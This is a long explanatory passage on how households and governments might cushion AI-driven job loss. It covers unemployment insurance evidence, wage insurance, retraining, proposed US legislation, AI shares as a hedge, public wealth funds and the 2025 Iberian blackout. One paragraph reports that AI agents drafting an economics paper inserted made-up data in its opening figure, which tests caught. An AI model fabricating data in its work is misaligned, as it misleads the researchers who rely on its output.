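A longer job search can also be worthwhile. Chetty (2008), in *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, estimated that 60% of the extra time people spend out of work when they receive benefits comes from a "liquidity effect". People without savings take the first job they can find because they need the money, and benefits let them wait for a better one, as richer people do anyway. The other 40% comes from benefits reducing the financial gain from working. A household with a large emergency fund may therefore also search for longer. Equitable Growth cites evidence that longer benefits lead to better job matches, particularly for women and less-educated workers. Edwards adds that people on benefits are less likely to give up looking for work.

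Supporters of generous benefits often argue that the disincentive stops mattering when jobs are scarce, because a vacancy that one person passes up goes to someone else. *Resilient by Design*, a proposal for two safety nets in an AI economy, makes this argument about lasting, economy-wide job scarcity. The Missouri study is a reason for caution, because although unemployment was high there in 2011, it fell about as much as it would have if the people who returned to work sooner had taken no jobs from others. But Missouri's employers were starting to hire again after a recession, and employers might not do so if AI permanently reduced the number of jobs.

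### A voluntary top-up in Sweden

Adverse selection has kept private job-loss insurance from selling in the United States, but Sweden offers workers some choice. Every worker there has basic cover, and those who want benefits closer to their old pay can join an unemployment fund for a subsidised premium.

Landais, Nekoei and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Based Selection in Unemployment Insurance*, found that workers who bought extra unemployment insurance were more than twice as likely to become unemployed as those who did not. Using changes in premiums and in workers' risks, they attributed 25% to 30% of the gap to riskier workers choosing the cover and the rest to moral hazard.

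Because moral hazard was so large, the researchers advise against forcing the top-up on people who value it little. They favour a compulsory minimum with a subsidised, voluntary top-up. The subsidy is essential because it keeps the price low enough to attract workers who are unlikely to claim. A country that copied the voluntary top-up without the subsidy could repeat the failure of the American products.

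The Swedish design might suit well-paid office workers who lose their jobs to AI, because their pay is often far above what a basic scheme will replace. It is less suitable as the main defence against a sudden wave of layoffs, because people have to join before they know they need it.

### When the next job pays less

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) followed American men who had been with an employer for at least three years and then lost their jobs in mass layoffs. They added up the men's lost earnings over the following 20 years, giving later years less weight. The loss was about 1.4 years of former pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, those losses are $70,000 and $140,000 respectively.

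A shared shock therefore puts more people out of work and roughly doubles the damage to each of them. This matters for AI because companies may not replace workers at a steady pace. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research finding that up to 90% of automation-related job losses have come in the first year of recessions.

Earnings losses after a layoff also vary between countries. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) used the same method in seven European countries to compare workers who lost their jobs in large layoffs with similar workers who kept theirs. Losses in Italy, Spain and Portugal were about three times as high as in Denmark and Sweden, with France and Austria in between, mainly because fewer southern workers found another job. In every country, many of those who did find one earned less because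 their old employer had paid more than others for similar work.

The comparison shows that a layoff does not inevitably lead to heavy long-term losses. The Nordic countries' benefits and job services may explain their smaller losses, but so could many other differences between the countries, such as their industries and how readily firms hire.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one, but only after the worker has taken a new job. The United States tried it under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying less than $50,000 could receive half the difference for two years. For most of the programme's life, each worker could receive at most $10,000 in total.

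The worker whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year and reach the $10,000 limit exactly. That total is a fifteenth of the $150,000 lost by retirement, so the programme provided little compensation.

Wage insurance helped mainly by getting people back to work. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the programme's age limit as a natural experiment, comparing workers on either side of 50. Those who qualified were more likely to be in work in the short run and earned more in total over the following years, mostly because they spent less time unemployed. The researchers calculated that the programme paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in other benefits.

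This evidence is encouraging and the method is strong, but it covers people around 50 who lost their jobs to imports while other employers were hiring. A 28-year-old programmer who quickly accepts a much worse job might give up a career that would have recovered. Employers could also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up half the difference. The programme stopped taking new groups of workers in July 2022, so new cases cannot add to the evidence.

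Robert Litan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has backed wage insurance for years. In *Wage insurance* (2016), he presented it as a policy both parties could accept. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) gives the details and costs of a plan to protect workers from AI disruption.

Whether wage insurance is affordable depends on how many workers find new jobs. In the earlier example of a region with one million workers earning $50,000, suppose 8% lose their jobs and all of them find work at $40,000. Paying half the difference costs $400 million a year. If 40% lose their jobs and all find work at the lower wage, the cost is $2 billion. If only half of that 40% find work, the cost falls to $1 billion, but the other 200,000 people have no wage and get nothing from the scheme. A low cost may therefore mean that the scheme is failing. Wage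 insurance has to supplement unemployment benefits, and it helps most when jobs are available but pay less.

### Retraining

Retraining could do more than wage insurance if it restored a worker's earning power, and many politicians prefer it. The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist American think tank, calls skills the most powerful defence against technological disruption.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the best-known American example, paid for training. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, reports that only 37% of the participants who received training found work in the occupation they had trained for. This doesn't show that the programme failed, because it doesn't tell us what the same people would have earned without it.

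*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) gives a better answer. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified for training, and some investigators approved more cases than others. Groups were assigned to investigators almost by chance, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not get in. After ten years, those who received the training had earned about $50,000 more in total, but their yearly advantage had shrunk over time and was gone by the end of the decade. The training and the income support that came with it made up part of the workers' lost income without permanently restoring their earning power.

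Some programmes do better, including those that prepare low-paid workers for particular industries. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of these programmes, which screen applicants and work closely with employers, and found that they raised earnings by between 12% and 34%. Participants are motivated and low-paid, so the results are weak evidence of how a laid-off accountant of 50 would fare. Organisers also need to know which industries will be hiring, and AI makes this harder to predict.

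Evermore would first put the money into the public Employment Service, which matches unemployed people with vacancies and once worked closely with the benefit system. This is probably better than a training course for a worker whose skills are still in demand elsewhere. Neither would help much if too few employers were hiring.

### The Wyden bill and its trigger

On October 23, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. The committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes it as a reform of unemployment insurance with extra help for people who lose their jobs to AI.

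The Senate Finance Committee's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. The weekly payment would be 75% of the worker's average pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. States could not set that maximum below two thirds of their average weekly wage.

In a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, the maximum weekly benefit would have to be at least $800. The worker on $50,000 would then get $721 a week. Someone on $100,000 would get $800, or 42% of their old pay, if the state chose the lowest permitted maximum. Highly paid office workers would still need savings under the reform.

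The bill also changes the trigger, the measurable condition that automatically starts extra weeks of benefits. The United States already has a programme with a trigger for long recessions, but Equitable Growth describes the trigger's conditions as so flawed that the programme has played a very limited role. Congress has had to pass temporary extensions nine times, which in 2020 left unemployed people with months of uncertainty.

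Wyden's draft builds on Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). The federal government would pay for all the extra weeks of unemployment benefits.

| Unemployment rate, three-month average | Extra weeks of benefits | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

Press reports on the 2026 draft give a lower figure for the top step. Blake (2026) writes in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that benefits could last 52 weeks at 8.5% unemployment. CBS News also reports a doubling to 52 weeks in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A state estimating its costs should check whether the final text means 52 weeks in total or 52 on top of the regular 26.

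The 2025 version has a second trigger based on how much unemployment has risen, which is a good design for a fast shock. It adds 13 weeks of benefits in every state once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. If that low was 4.1%, the extra weeks would begin at 4.6%, well before unemployment reached 5.5%.

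Both triggers could still miss damage from AI, because the unemployment rate does not count as unemployed graduates who settle for shop work or people who have stopped looking for a job. The half-point rule also uses only the national rate, so a state where unemployment rose from 3% to 5.2% while the rest of the country did well would normally get no extra weeks. A trigger based on the share of adults in work, or on each state's own rise in unemployment, would catch more of these cases.

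Wyden proposes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside regular unemployment insurance, such as gig workers. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for 26 weeks and also covered people looking for their first job, including graduates who don't now qualify for unemployment insurance.

A new Transition Wages programme would support people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI. Blake reports up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call account of income support lasting up to two years. Administrators would have to decide who lost a job because of AI, and employers' explanations are unreliable. Workers would also have reason to blame AI if doing so brought them extra money. EPI's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by calling for stronger support after job loss for any reason.

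Wyden's announcement gives no total cost. The federal cost would depend mostly on how many people used the extra weeks. For every million people who drew 13 more weeks at $721 a week, it would be $9.4 billion. A companion bill would put an excise tax on data centre operators and remove several of their tax breaks to help pay for worker assistance. The tax has an advantage over payroll contributions because its revenue need not fall when wages do. But the companies that save most on wages may not own data centres, so they may not pay the tax.

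Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a rival plan in which the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers. Another option is to charge employers for their own layoffs, which states already do to some extent. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that caps on employer contributions often let companies with many layoffs avoid the full cost.

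Workers cannot yet count on Wyden's bill. On October 26, Blake described it as draft legislation with long odds in a Republican-controlled committee, and the published text has no bill number. The unofficial tracker congress.wiki (2025) shows no progress on its predecessor after the day it was introduced. If the bill has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to start again. Even if it passed, states could wait until January 2028 to apply the new minimum standards.

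### Funds run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting unions and other worker organisations run part of the system. Workers could choose between their state's fund and a certified "worker choice" fund, and their payroll contributions would go to the one they chose. The worker choice fund would pay benefits, help members find work and connect them with training. Employer and worker contributions would finance it, along with a federal subsidy.

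A union that knows an industry may spot coming layoffs early and have better contacts for finding new jobs than a state office. Hertel-Fernandez also wants the funds to bring more workers into contact with unions, so that they gain a say in how employers introduce AI. That appeals to union supporters and presumably gives many Republicans a reason to oppose the idea. In a poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments for and against.

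If the state paid every fund the same amount per member, funds for workers in threatened occupations would run short. Suppose the average worker has an 8% chance of losing a job and receiving $12,500, so the state transfers $1,000 per member. A fund for translators, whose chance might be 20%, would need $2,500 per member. The state would have to pay more for members in threatened occupations and guess those risks in advance. A fund whose members all do similar work would also need a federal backstop in case many of them lost their jobs at once.

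Evermore's warning applies here too, because Hertel-Fernandez would add his funds to the existing system, and in 2020 the states struggled to run even a few new programmes beside the old one. He wants to repair unemployment insurance more broadly at the same time, but the repair should come first, because a state that cannot pay its own claimants on time is unlikely to transfer money reliably to dozens of separate funds.

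### If the jobs do not come back

Equitable Growth supports longer and higher benefits but argues that even a reformed system would fall short if AI reshaped the labour market. Unemployment insurance is designed for workers who need time to find a suitable job. It does not create vacancies or restore the value of old skills. If similar workers in several industries lost their jobs at once, they would compete for the same openings and search for longer. When their benefits ended, those who could not move to another programme would have to cut their spending steeply, as researchers saw after the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009.

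*Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would extend benefits and add retraining and wage insurance if the rise in unemployment is short. If joblessness is large and persistent, support would shift to an income guarantee, with less emphasis on getting people into work.

It is hard to tell early on whether laid-off workers will eventually find new jobs or face a lasting shortage of work. Someone who has been unemployed for six months could be in either situation. Planners could track whether vacancies recover after a wave of layoffs and what people earn when they return to work. If vacancies recover but pay does not, wage insurance is the better tool. If neither recovers for several years, repeatedly extending benefits by 13 weeks only postpones the decision about whether to provide a permanent income.

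## Owning AI shares, or a share in AI

A worker whose skills have permanently lost their value needs an income that doesn't depend on wages. Shares in companies that profit from AI could provide one, because they may rise in value in the same event that eliminates the worker's job. Advisers who expect rapid progress in AI recommend this hedge to individuals more often than any other.

The loss could be very large. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches educated people at all cognitive work, could push wages below what a person needs to live on. This is an extreme case, since average wages have risen through two centuries of automation and most economists expect that to continue.

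A household can estimate how many shares it would need. If AI shares triple in the same event, $75,000 worth bought beforehand would gain $150,000, which is what the previous section's worker lost by taking a lower-paid job. If wages disappear altogether and a portfolio can safely pay out 4% a year, replacing $50,000 a year takes $1.25 million.

### Save more, or take the trip to Italy

In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Benjamin Todd (2024), who used to run the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advises people to build up savings before wages collapse, choose investments that gain from AI and consider borrowing at a long-term fixed rate. He also suggests citizenship of a country likely to control much of the wealth from AI, such as the United States, because it will have more to redistribute, so his private plan relies partly on a public system.

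Todd gives his reasons in the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025). If people spend all their savings and AGI doesn't arrive soon, they will have no pension. Spending 20% more for five years would buy them little more than an extra holiday. If AGI does arrive, the rush to build data centres and robots could make capital scarce and multiply savings a hundredfold. Todd also cites Merton's portfolio problem, a standard calculation of how much an investor should spend each year. He says that even a sizeable chance of money becoming useless justifies spending only 1% or 2% more than usual.

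John-Clark Levin, who researches the path to superhuman AI, tells people to take the family trip to Italy now. He argues that if AGI goes well, everyone will be so much richer that the money saved by skipping the trip will add little to their lives in 2040, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. He thinks people in their thirties or younger will usually get more from a dollar spent today than from one spent after 2050, though he doesn't recommend running up credit card debt. Elon Musk goes further, telling people not to bother saving for retirement. He expects a high universal income, but Fortune (2026) reports that he also warned of social unrest.

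One reader replied to Levin that if today's big companies survive the transition, $1,000 invested now might become $1 million by 2040 and buy things that nobody can buy today. Levin thinks the expected return is far lower once you allow for catastrophes and government redistribution of wealth. He adds that small shareholders would keep a lasting advantage only under an odd balance of power, in which wealth is concentrated enough to shut out billions of people but the largest owners cannot dispossess the small ones.

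Another reader replied that savings matter more outside the United States, because most governments have no big AI companies to tax. A third objected to the focus on individuals, arguing that neighbours will be more useful in a disaster than tinned food and that the real problem is who controls AI. Levin answered that he spends most of his effort on the collective response.

Savings would be a great help to someone out of work while politicians argue over a permanent income, and the debate over enormous returns distracts from this more ordinary reason to save. Suppose the trip costs $7,500, and the same money put into AI shares grows tenfold. The resulting $75,000 would cover almost 21 months of expenses for the previous section's worker, who spends $3,600 a month.

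As a rule of thumb, some people who expect AGI soon multiply their normal retirement saving by the chance that AGI does not arrive before they retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40% would save $4,000 a year instead of $10,000. The rule is a poor guide for anyone worried about losing a job to AI, because it treats savings as worthless if AGI arrives, which is the case those savings are meant to cover.

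### Who owns the shares

In an April 2026 Gallup survey cited by The Motley Fool, 58% of American adults owned shares, either directly or through funds or retirement accounts. Most of them own little. The Federal Reserve's 2022 household survey also found that 58% of families held shares in some form, but the median holding in the bottom half was only $12,600 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*).

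At a 4% payout, $12,600 in shares provides $504 a year, or $5,040 if the shares rise tenfold. They would have to rise about a hundredfold to replace a $50,000 salary.

The Federal Reserve published newer figures, from the 2025 survey, in *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026). The share of families owning stocks directly fell from 21% in 2022 to 19.0% in 2025, while the typical holding among those families rose 83% to $30,000 (Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). The top 10% of families own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts, and a household with $1 million in stocks is richer than about four in five families (Liverance (2026), in *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American*). The richest 1% own more than half of the country's stock wealth, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading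 Near Record Highs* (2026).

The problem is worse for young people. Rising share prices helped make families headed by someone aged 75 or over the wealthiest age group in the United States, while the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025 (ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026)). Yet it is young workers whose employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. Those who own shares often hold them in a retirement account, and Americans who withdraw that money early usually pay a 10% penalty on top of income tax.

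AI has probably already widened the wealth gap. Wealth inequality started rising again mainly because of three years of strong stock market gains, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), and CBS News attributes much of the 2025 gain to investment in AI. By November 2026, the top 1% held 32.5% of U.S. household wealth and the bottom half held 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026).

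### What the hedge costs

When many investors want the same protection, they push up its price, and *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models by how much. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the body of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, and they revised the text in a loop. The tests caught some serious faults, including made-up data in the opening figure, but missed others. Chen wrote the preface and corrected a handful of errors himself.

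The model has two groups. A typical household, which stands for ordinary investors, receives a share α of all consumption. The rest goes to AI owners, such as founders with private stakes. In most years total consumption grows by 2% and the split stays the same. But each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by a fraction η and cuts the household's share to φ times its former level. Leaving out the year's ordinary growth:

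*household consumption after the event = φ(1 + η) × consumption before it*

Chen sets both φ and η at 0.5. The household's consumption is then 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times its original level, so it falls by 25% even though the economy has grown by half.

AI shares pay 15% of all dividends before the event and 32% afterwards. Total dividends also grow by half, so dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level and those from other shares to only 1.2 times. The extra money arrives when the household has just become poorer. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, one more dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the event as before.

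Investors will therefore pay extra for AI shares. If the yearly chance of the event is 0.1%, the price per dollar of dividend is $10.40 for AI shares and $9.80 for others. At 0.5%, the prices are $15.50 and $11.10. At 1%, they are $26.50 and $13.30, so AI shares cost about twice as much. A risk of human extinction lowers the premium, because investors who die can't use the dividends. If a fifth of singularities killed everyone, AI shares would cost 1.7 times as much as others, rather than about twice as much.

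Even at these prices, the hedge is only partial. Households cannot buy founders' stakes, or shares in companies that are still private or do not exist yet, and much of the gain may go to the people who own them. If households could buy all of these, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear.

Suppose a household has $26,500 to invest when the yearly chance of the event is 1%. AI shares would pay it $1,000 a year, and other shares almost $2,000. After the event, the AI shares would pay $3,200 a year and the others about $2,400. By choosing AI shares, the household would give up about half its dividend income in every year before the event to get about a third more afterwards. Its AI shares would also still sell for more per dollar of dividend than other shares, because in the model the event can happen again.

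Whether real AI shares carry such a premium is uncertain. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but Chen's paper acknowledges that higher profits explain part of that. The twofold price comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured it. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by contrast, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson think that investors who take advanced AI seriously could make 10 to 100 times their money, and that the market has not priced this in. If they are right, AI shares are a cheap hedge, but if the premium in Chen's model is real, ordinary buyers are already paying heavily for the hedge.

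The paper also argues (Proposition 3) that households that dislike risk enough may block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, because they cannot insure against losing from it. In a numerical example, the household permanently gives up 1% of its consumption to stop AI, even though a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one.

Chen warns in the preface that the proposition is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is left out. People who might be killed have a reason to stop AI even if their incomes are fully insured. The numerical example includes a 5% chance of extinction, so it only weakly supports the claim. The underlying idea is still plausible, since people who own no part of AI have less reason to accept its risks.

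### A tax instead of a portfolio

A government could insure the household by taxing the AI owners after the event. In the model it takes a fraction τ of their consumption, loses a fraction δτ of the revenue to waste and gives the household the rest. Waste therefore grows with the tax rate. The result is the same as if the household's share had fallen less:

*effective φ = φ + τ(1 − δτ)(1 − φα) / α*

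In this example, the household starts with 70% of consumption (α = 0.7), the tax rate is 30% and δ is 0.5, so the government wastes 15% of the money it collects. The formula gives 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.65 / 0.7, or about 0.74. Multiplying this by the 1.5 for economic growth gives 1.105, so household consumption rises by about 10% instead of falling by 25%.

The paper also considers a much larger event, where output grows tenfold (η = 9) and the household keeps only a twentieth of its former share (φ = 0.05). The household's consumption halves without a transfer, but rises to 3.5 times its original level with a 30% tax and much heavier waste (δ = 0.9). The table shows both cases for an economy that starts with $100 of consumption.

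| | Household | AI owners | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either event | $70 | $30 | – |
| Output up by half, no tax | $52.50 | $97.50 | – |
| Output up by half, 30% tax | $77.36 | $68.25 | $4.39 |
| Output up tenfold, no tax | $35 | $965 | – |
| Output up tenfold, 30% tax | $246 | $676 | $78 |

In the smaller event, the owners still have more than twice what they started with after paying the tax. A 20% rate would be enough to restore the household's original $70, and in the larger event about 4% would be enough, despite the waste. Growth on that scale makes even a badly run transfer worthwhile, which is a good reason to write the rules in advance.

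A credible promise of transfers would also lower the price of AI shares, because households would have less need to hold them as a hedge. People who had paid extra for that protection would lose some of their money.

But the household in the model is an average. Its 70% covers both wages and investments, and it buys whatever public shares it wants. A family with one wage and no shares could lose far more than 25%. How the government divides the transfer among families would matter as much as the tax rate.

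### Property, taxes and the right companies

Shares protect a household only if the household can still enforce its ownership after the shock. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that money will keep its power once AI replaces most labour, and that radical measures to make people more equal are unlikely. *Keeping capital is the challenge* agrees that the value of capital will probably soar, but questions whether small investors can keep it. Small investors rely on courts, brokers and share registers. If AI makes it easy to forge documents and break into communications, they may be unable to prove what they own or check that they receive what they are owed.

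This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't favour either kind of protection. A government that cannot keep a reliable share register would also struggle to assess taxes or pay benefits to the right people. Paper records and holdings spread over two brokers would help with a temporary failure, but would not protect against confiscation by the government.

Chen's formula for the tax assumes that owners do not shrink their taxable income or slow their investment in response, but some might move abroad. The tax in the formula also covers what the owners consume. A tax on ordinary income would miss much of founders' gains, because they can hold shares that rise in value for years while selling very few. Todd still expects redistribution to survive, unless an authoritarian government or a company gains enough power to ignore voters. He reasons that welfare programmes already exist and that voters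 will not accept a few trillionaires alongside mass poverty.

Investors also need to own the right companies. After the dotcom boom, John Reckenthaler of the research firm Morningstar examined how an enthusiast who put everything into technology shares in 1999 would have done. According to Monevator's *First they came for the call centres*, the investor would have beaten inflation but, despite being right about the internet, lagged the market unless the portfolio included Amazon.

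AI developers may face the same problem if competition forces down their prices. *Keeping capital is the challenge* suggests that chip makers, mining companies and power producers might then keep more of the profit. It advises ordinary investors to diversify and hold for the long term. A broad fund gains less from an AI boom, but its investors don't have to guess which companies will win. Neither a broad fund nor shares in chosen AI companies will help if the biggest gains go to companies that aren't publicly traded.

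### The fall in autumn 2026

AI shares can also drop when their owners need the money. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reports that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

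If the worker in the previous section had kept the $9,000 emergency fund in chip shares from the start of October, it would have shrunk to $6,750 by the end of November. With unemployment benefits, that would last less than four and a half months instead of almost six. Anyone who had borrowed to buy the shares would still have owed the full loan.

A hedge can lose money in good times and still serve its purpose, just as fire insurance costs money in years without a fire. If AI proved disappointing, AI shares would fall but their owners would probably keep their jobs. But in November, AI shares fell while employers were cutting jobs, which they attributed partly to AI. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI projects and whether the spending would pay off. A company can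 lay people off to pay for AI long before AI makes money for shareholders.

Two bad months show that the hedge cannot replace an emergency fund, though they do not prove that it will fail over ten years. A household should first keep several months' expenses in cash, then invest in a broad fund, and only then consider adding AI shares with money it can leave alone for years. People who work for AI companies have the least reason to add them, because they could lose their jobs at the same time as their shares lose value.

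The next fall in share prices will affect many families, even if they never chose to bet on AI. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

### Giving everyone a share

Universal basic capital, as Web Directions' *What remains scarce after AGI?* defines it, would give citizens an ownership share in capital assets. They would have property rights and receive a share of the returns, like any other shareholder. A public wealth fund differs slightly because the government owns the investments for everyone, and politicians decide whether to pay citizens a dividend or spend the returns on public services.

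AI companies themselves have suggested ways to give the public a share in AI. Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among the policy ideas it published in October 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. The US government has already taken shares in a technology company, acquiring about 10% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

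Congress has also created a small form of citizen capital. Under a 2025 tax law, American children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 in an account invested in US shares. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday. Adults who are out of work now are not eligible for the $1,000.

Alaska has the best-known dividend. Its voters decided in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first, but it bought less than a third as much. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part time. These payments are too small to show much about what people would do if they could live on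 the dividend.

The dividend can also be cut. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it because the state had a budget deficit, and Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the veto. Residents do not own individual shares in the fund, so they had nothing to sell or sue over. A government would find it harder to take money from personal accounts, but people could sell their shares too early or lose them to creditors.

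Norway saves its oil revenue in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each resident. The government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, and it spends this through the national budget rather than paying residents directly. Because it withdraws so little, it can wait out a bad market, which a laid-off worker often can't do. But Norway has had decades of oil income to build the fund since its first deposit in 1996. A country that starts a fund when AI is already displacing workers has much less time to build it.

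Buying AI shares at market prices would be a slow and expensive way to catch up. A government could instead require large companies to give the fund new shares each year. If the fund received 1% of each company's shares every year, it would own almost 10% after a decade. Unlike a household, it could also take stakes in private companies and in new ones as they grew. That would fill much of the gap in Chen's model, but existing shareholders would bear the cost, and some founders might move abroad to avoid it.

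By a rough calculation, such a stake could pay each American about $670 a year, or $2,700 for a family of four. Bloomberg Government reports that the top 1% held $55 trillion, or 31.7% of household wealth, which puts the total at about $173 trillion. If a third of that is in shares, households own about $57 trillion worth. A tenth of those shares, paying out 4% a year, would provide $228 billion to divide among 340 million Americans.

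If all share prices then rose tenfold, the family would get $27,000 a year. A family relying on its own $12,600 in shares would get $5,040. The public stake would be worth far more to most families, but the $2,700 a year it would pay at today's prices would not support anyone through a long period without work.

A company can also make a windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. A company that promised 20% of any yearly profit above $200 billion would owe $60 billion in a year when it earned $500 billion. That is $176 for each American or about $7 for each person in the world. Such a promise costs little to make before the profits exist, and it needs at least a contract to be credible.

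The OpenAI Foundation has a more solid claim, because it received about 26% of OpenAI's business when the company restructured in October 2025. But the foundation's board decides where the money goes, and citizens have no right to any of it. One advantage of windfall commitments over national funds is that they could send money to countries with no AI companies to tax.

Public ownership also creates a conflict of interest. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies has a reason to go easy on them when it writes safety rules or investigates accidents. Norway reduces this danger by investing abroad, with small stakes in thousands of companies. An American fund could do something similar by holding the whole market and giving up its votes. Holding the whole market would also protect it from a fall like the one in autumn 2026.

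Starting early matters more than getting the dividend right. A government could begin collecting small stakes now, reinvest the returns, and start payments automatically when employees' share of national income has stayed below a chosen level for a year or two.

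## Getting through outages, cyberattacks and epidemics

When a service fails, people depend on what they have stored, on whoever lives nearby and on the public systems that still work. A dividend from AI shares does not help someone whose oxygen machine has just stopped. Needs also change over time, so a torch and some cash solve many problems on the first evening but few a month later.

### The first hours: Spain and Portugal without power

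Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025. An expert inquiry attributed the blackout to a combination of technical faults, including weak voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. Nobody attacked the grid, but households would face many of the same problems if hackers shut it down.

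At home, people who relied on electrical medical equipment were in the most danger. Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues (2025), in *Blackout in Spain*, report that home oxygen concentrators, which draw oxygen from the air for people with weak lungs, typically have no battery. Portable ones run for two to eight hours on battery. The table compares those limits with when the grid came back, using times from Power Peak Digest, Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* and Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*.

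| Time in Spain | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Power fails in both countries |
| 14:33 | The weakest portable oxygen batteries run out |
| 15:30 | Eight separate sections of the Spanish grid are running |
| 20:33 | The strongest portable oxygen batteries run out |
| 22:00 | The grid meets 43% of expected Spanish demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully back |
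| 07:00 | The grid meets about 99% of Spanish demand |

Patients on home oxygen usually had a spare cylinder, but its size varied. Many went to a hospital or health centre with a generator, and at least one person died after a home ventilator failed. For these households, a second battery or a full cylinder matters more than tinned food.

Other households needed little more than a torch, a battery radio, some cash and food they could eat cold. The weather was mild and most people had power again within a day. But four of the eight officially reported deaths came from carbon monoxide or fires, as people turned to other sources of light, heat or power. Anyone who buys a generator should run it outdoors and buy a battery-powered carbon monoxide alarm.

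The blackout made it harder to call for help. Mobile masts worked only as long as their batteries or generators lasted, and in some areas calls to the emergency number did not connect. Most petrol stations could not pump fuel. Some ambulance services had older radios that didn't need the mobile network, but the crews often did not know how to use them. Hospitals struggled to reach staff who were at home. Castro-Delgado and colleagues found that no emergency medical service in Spain had a plan for a blackout. Crews improvised by postponing non-urgent journeys and plugging ambulances into hospital generators. The researchers relied on press coverage, government information and reports from medical staff, so their account is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it happened.

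A family can agree in advance where to meet if the phones fail, but it depends on others to keep phone masts running. The leader of the European inquiry into the blackout wants telecommunications guaranteed for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*.

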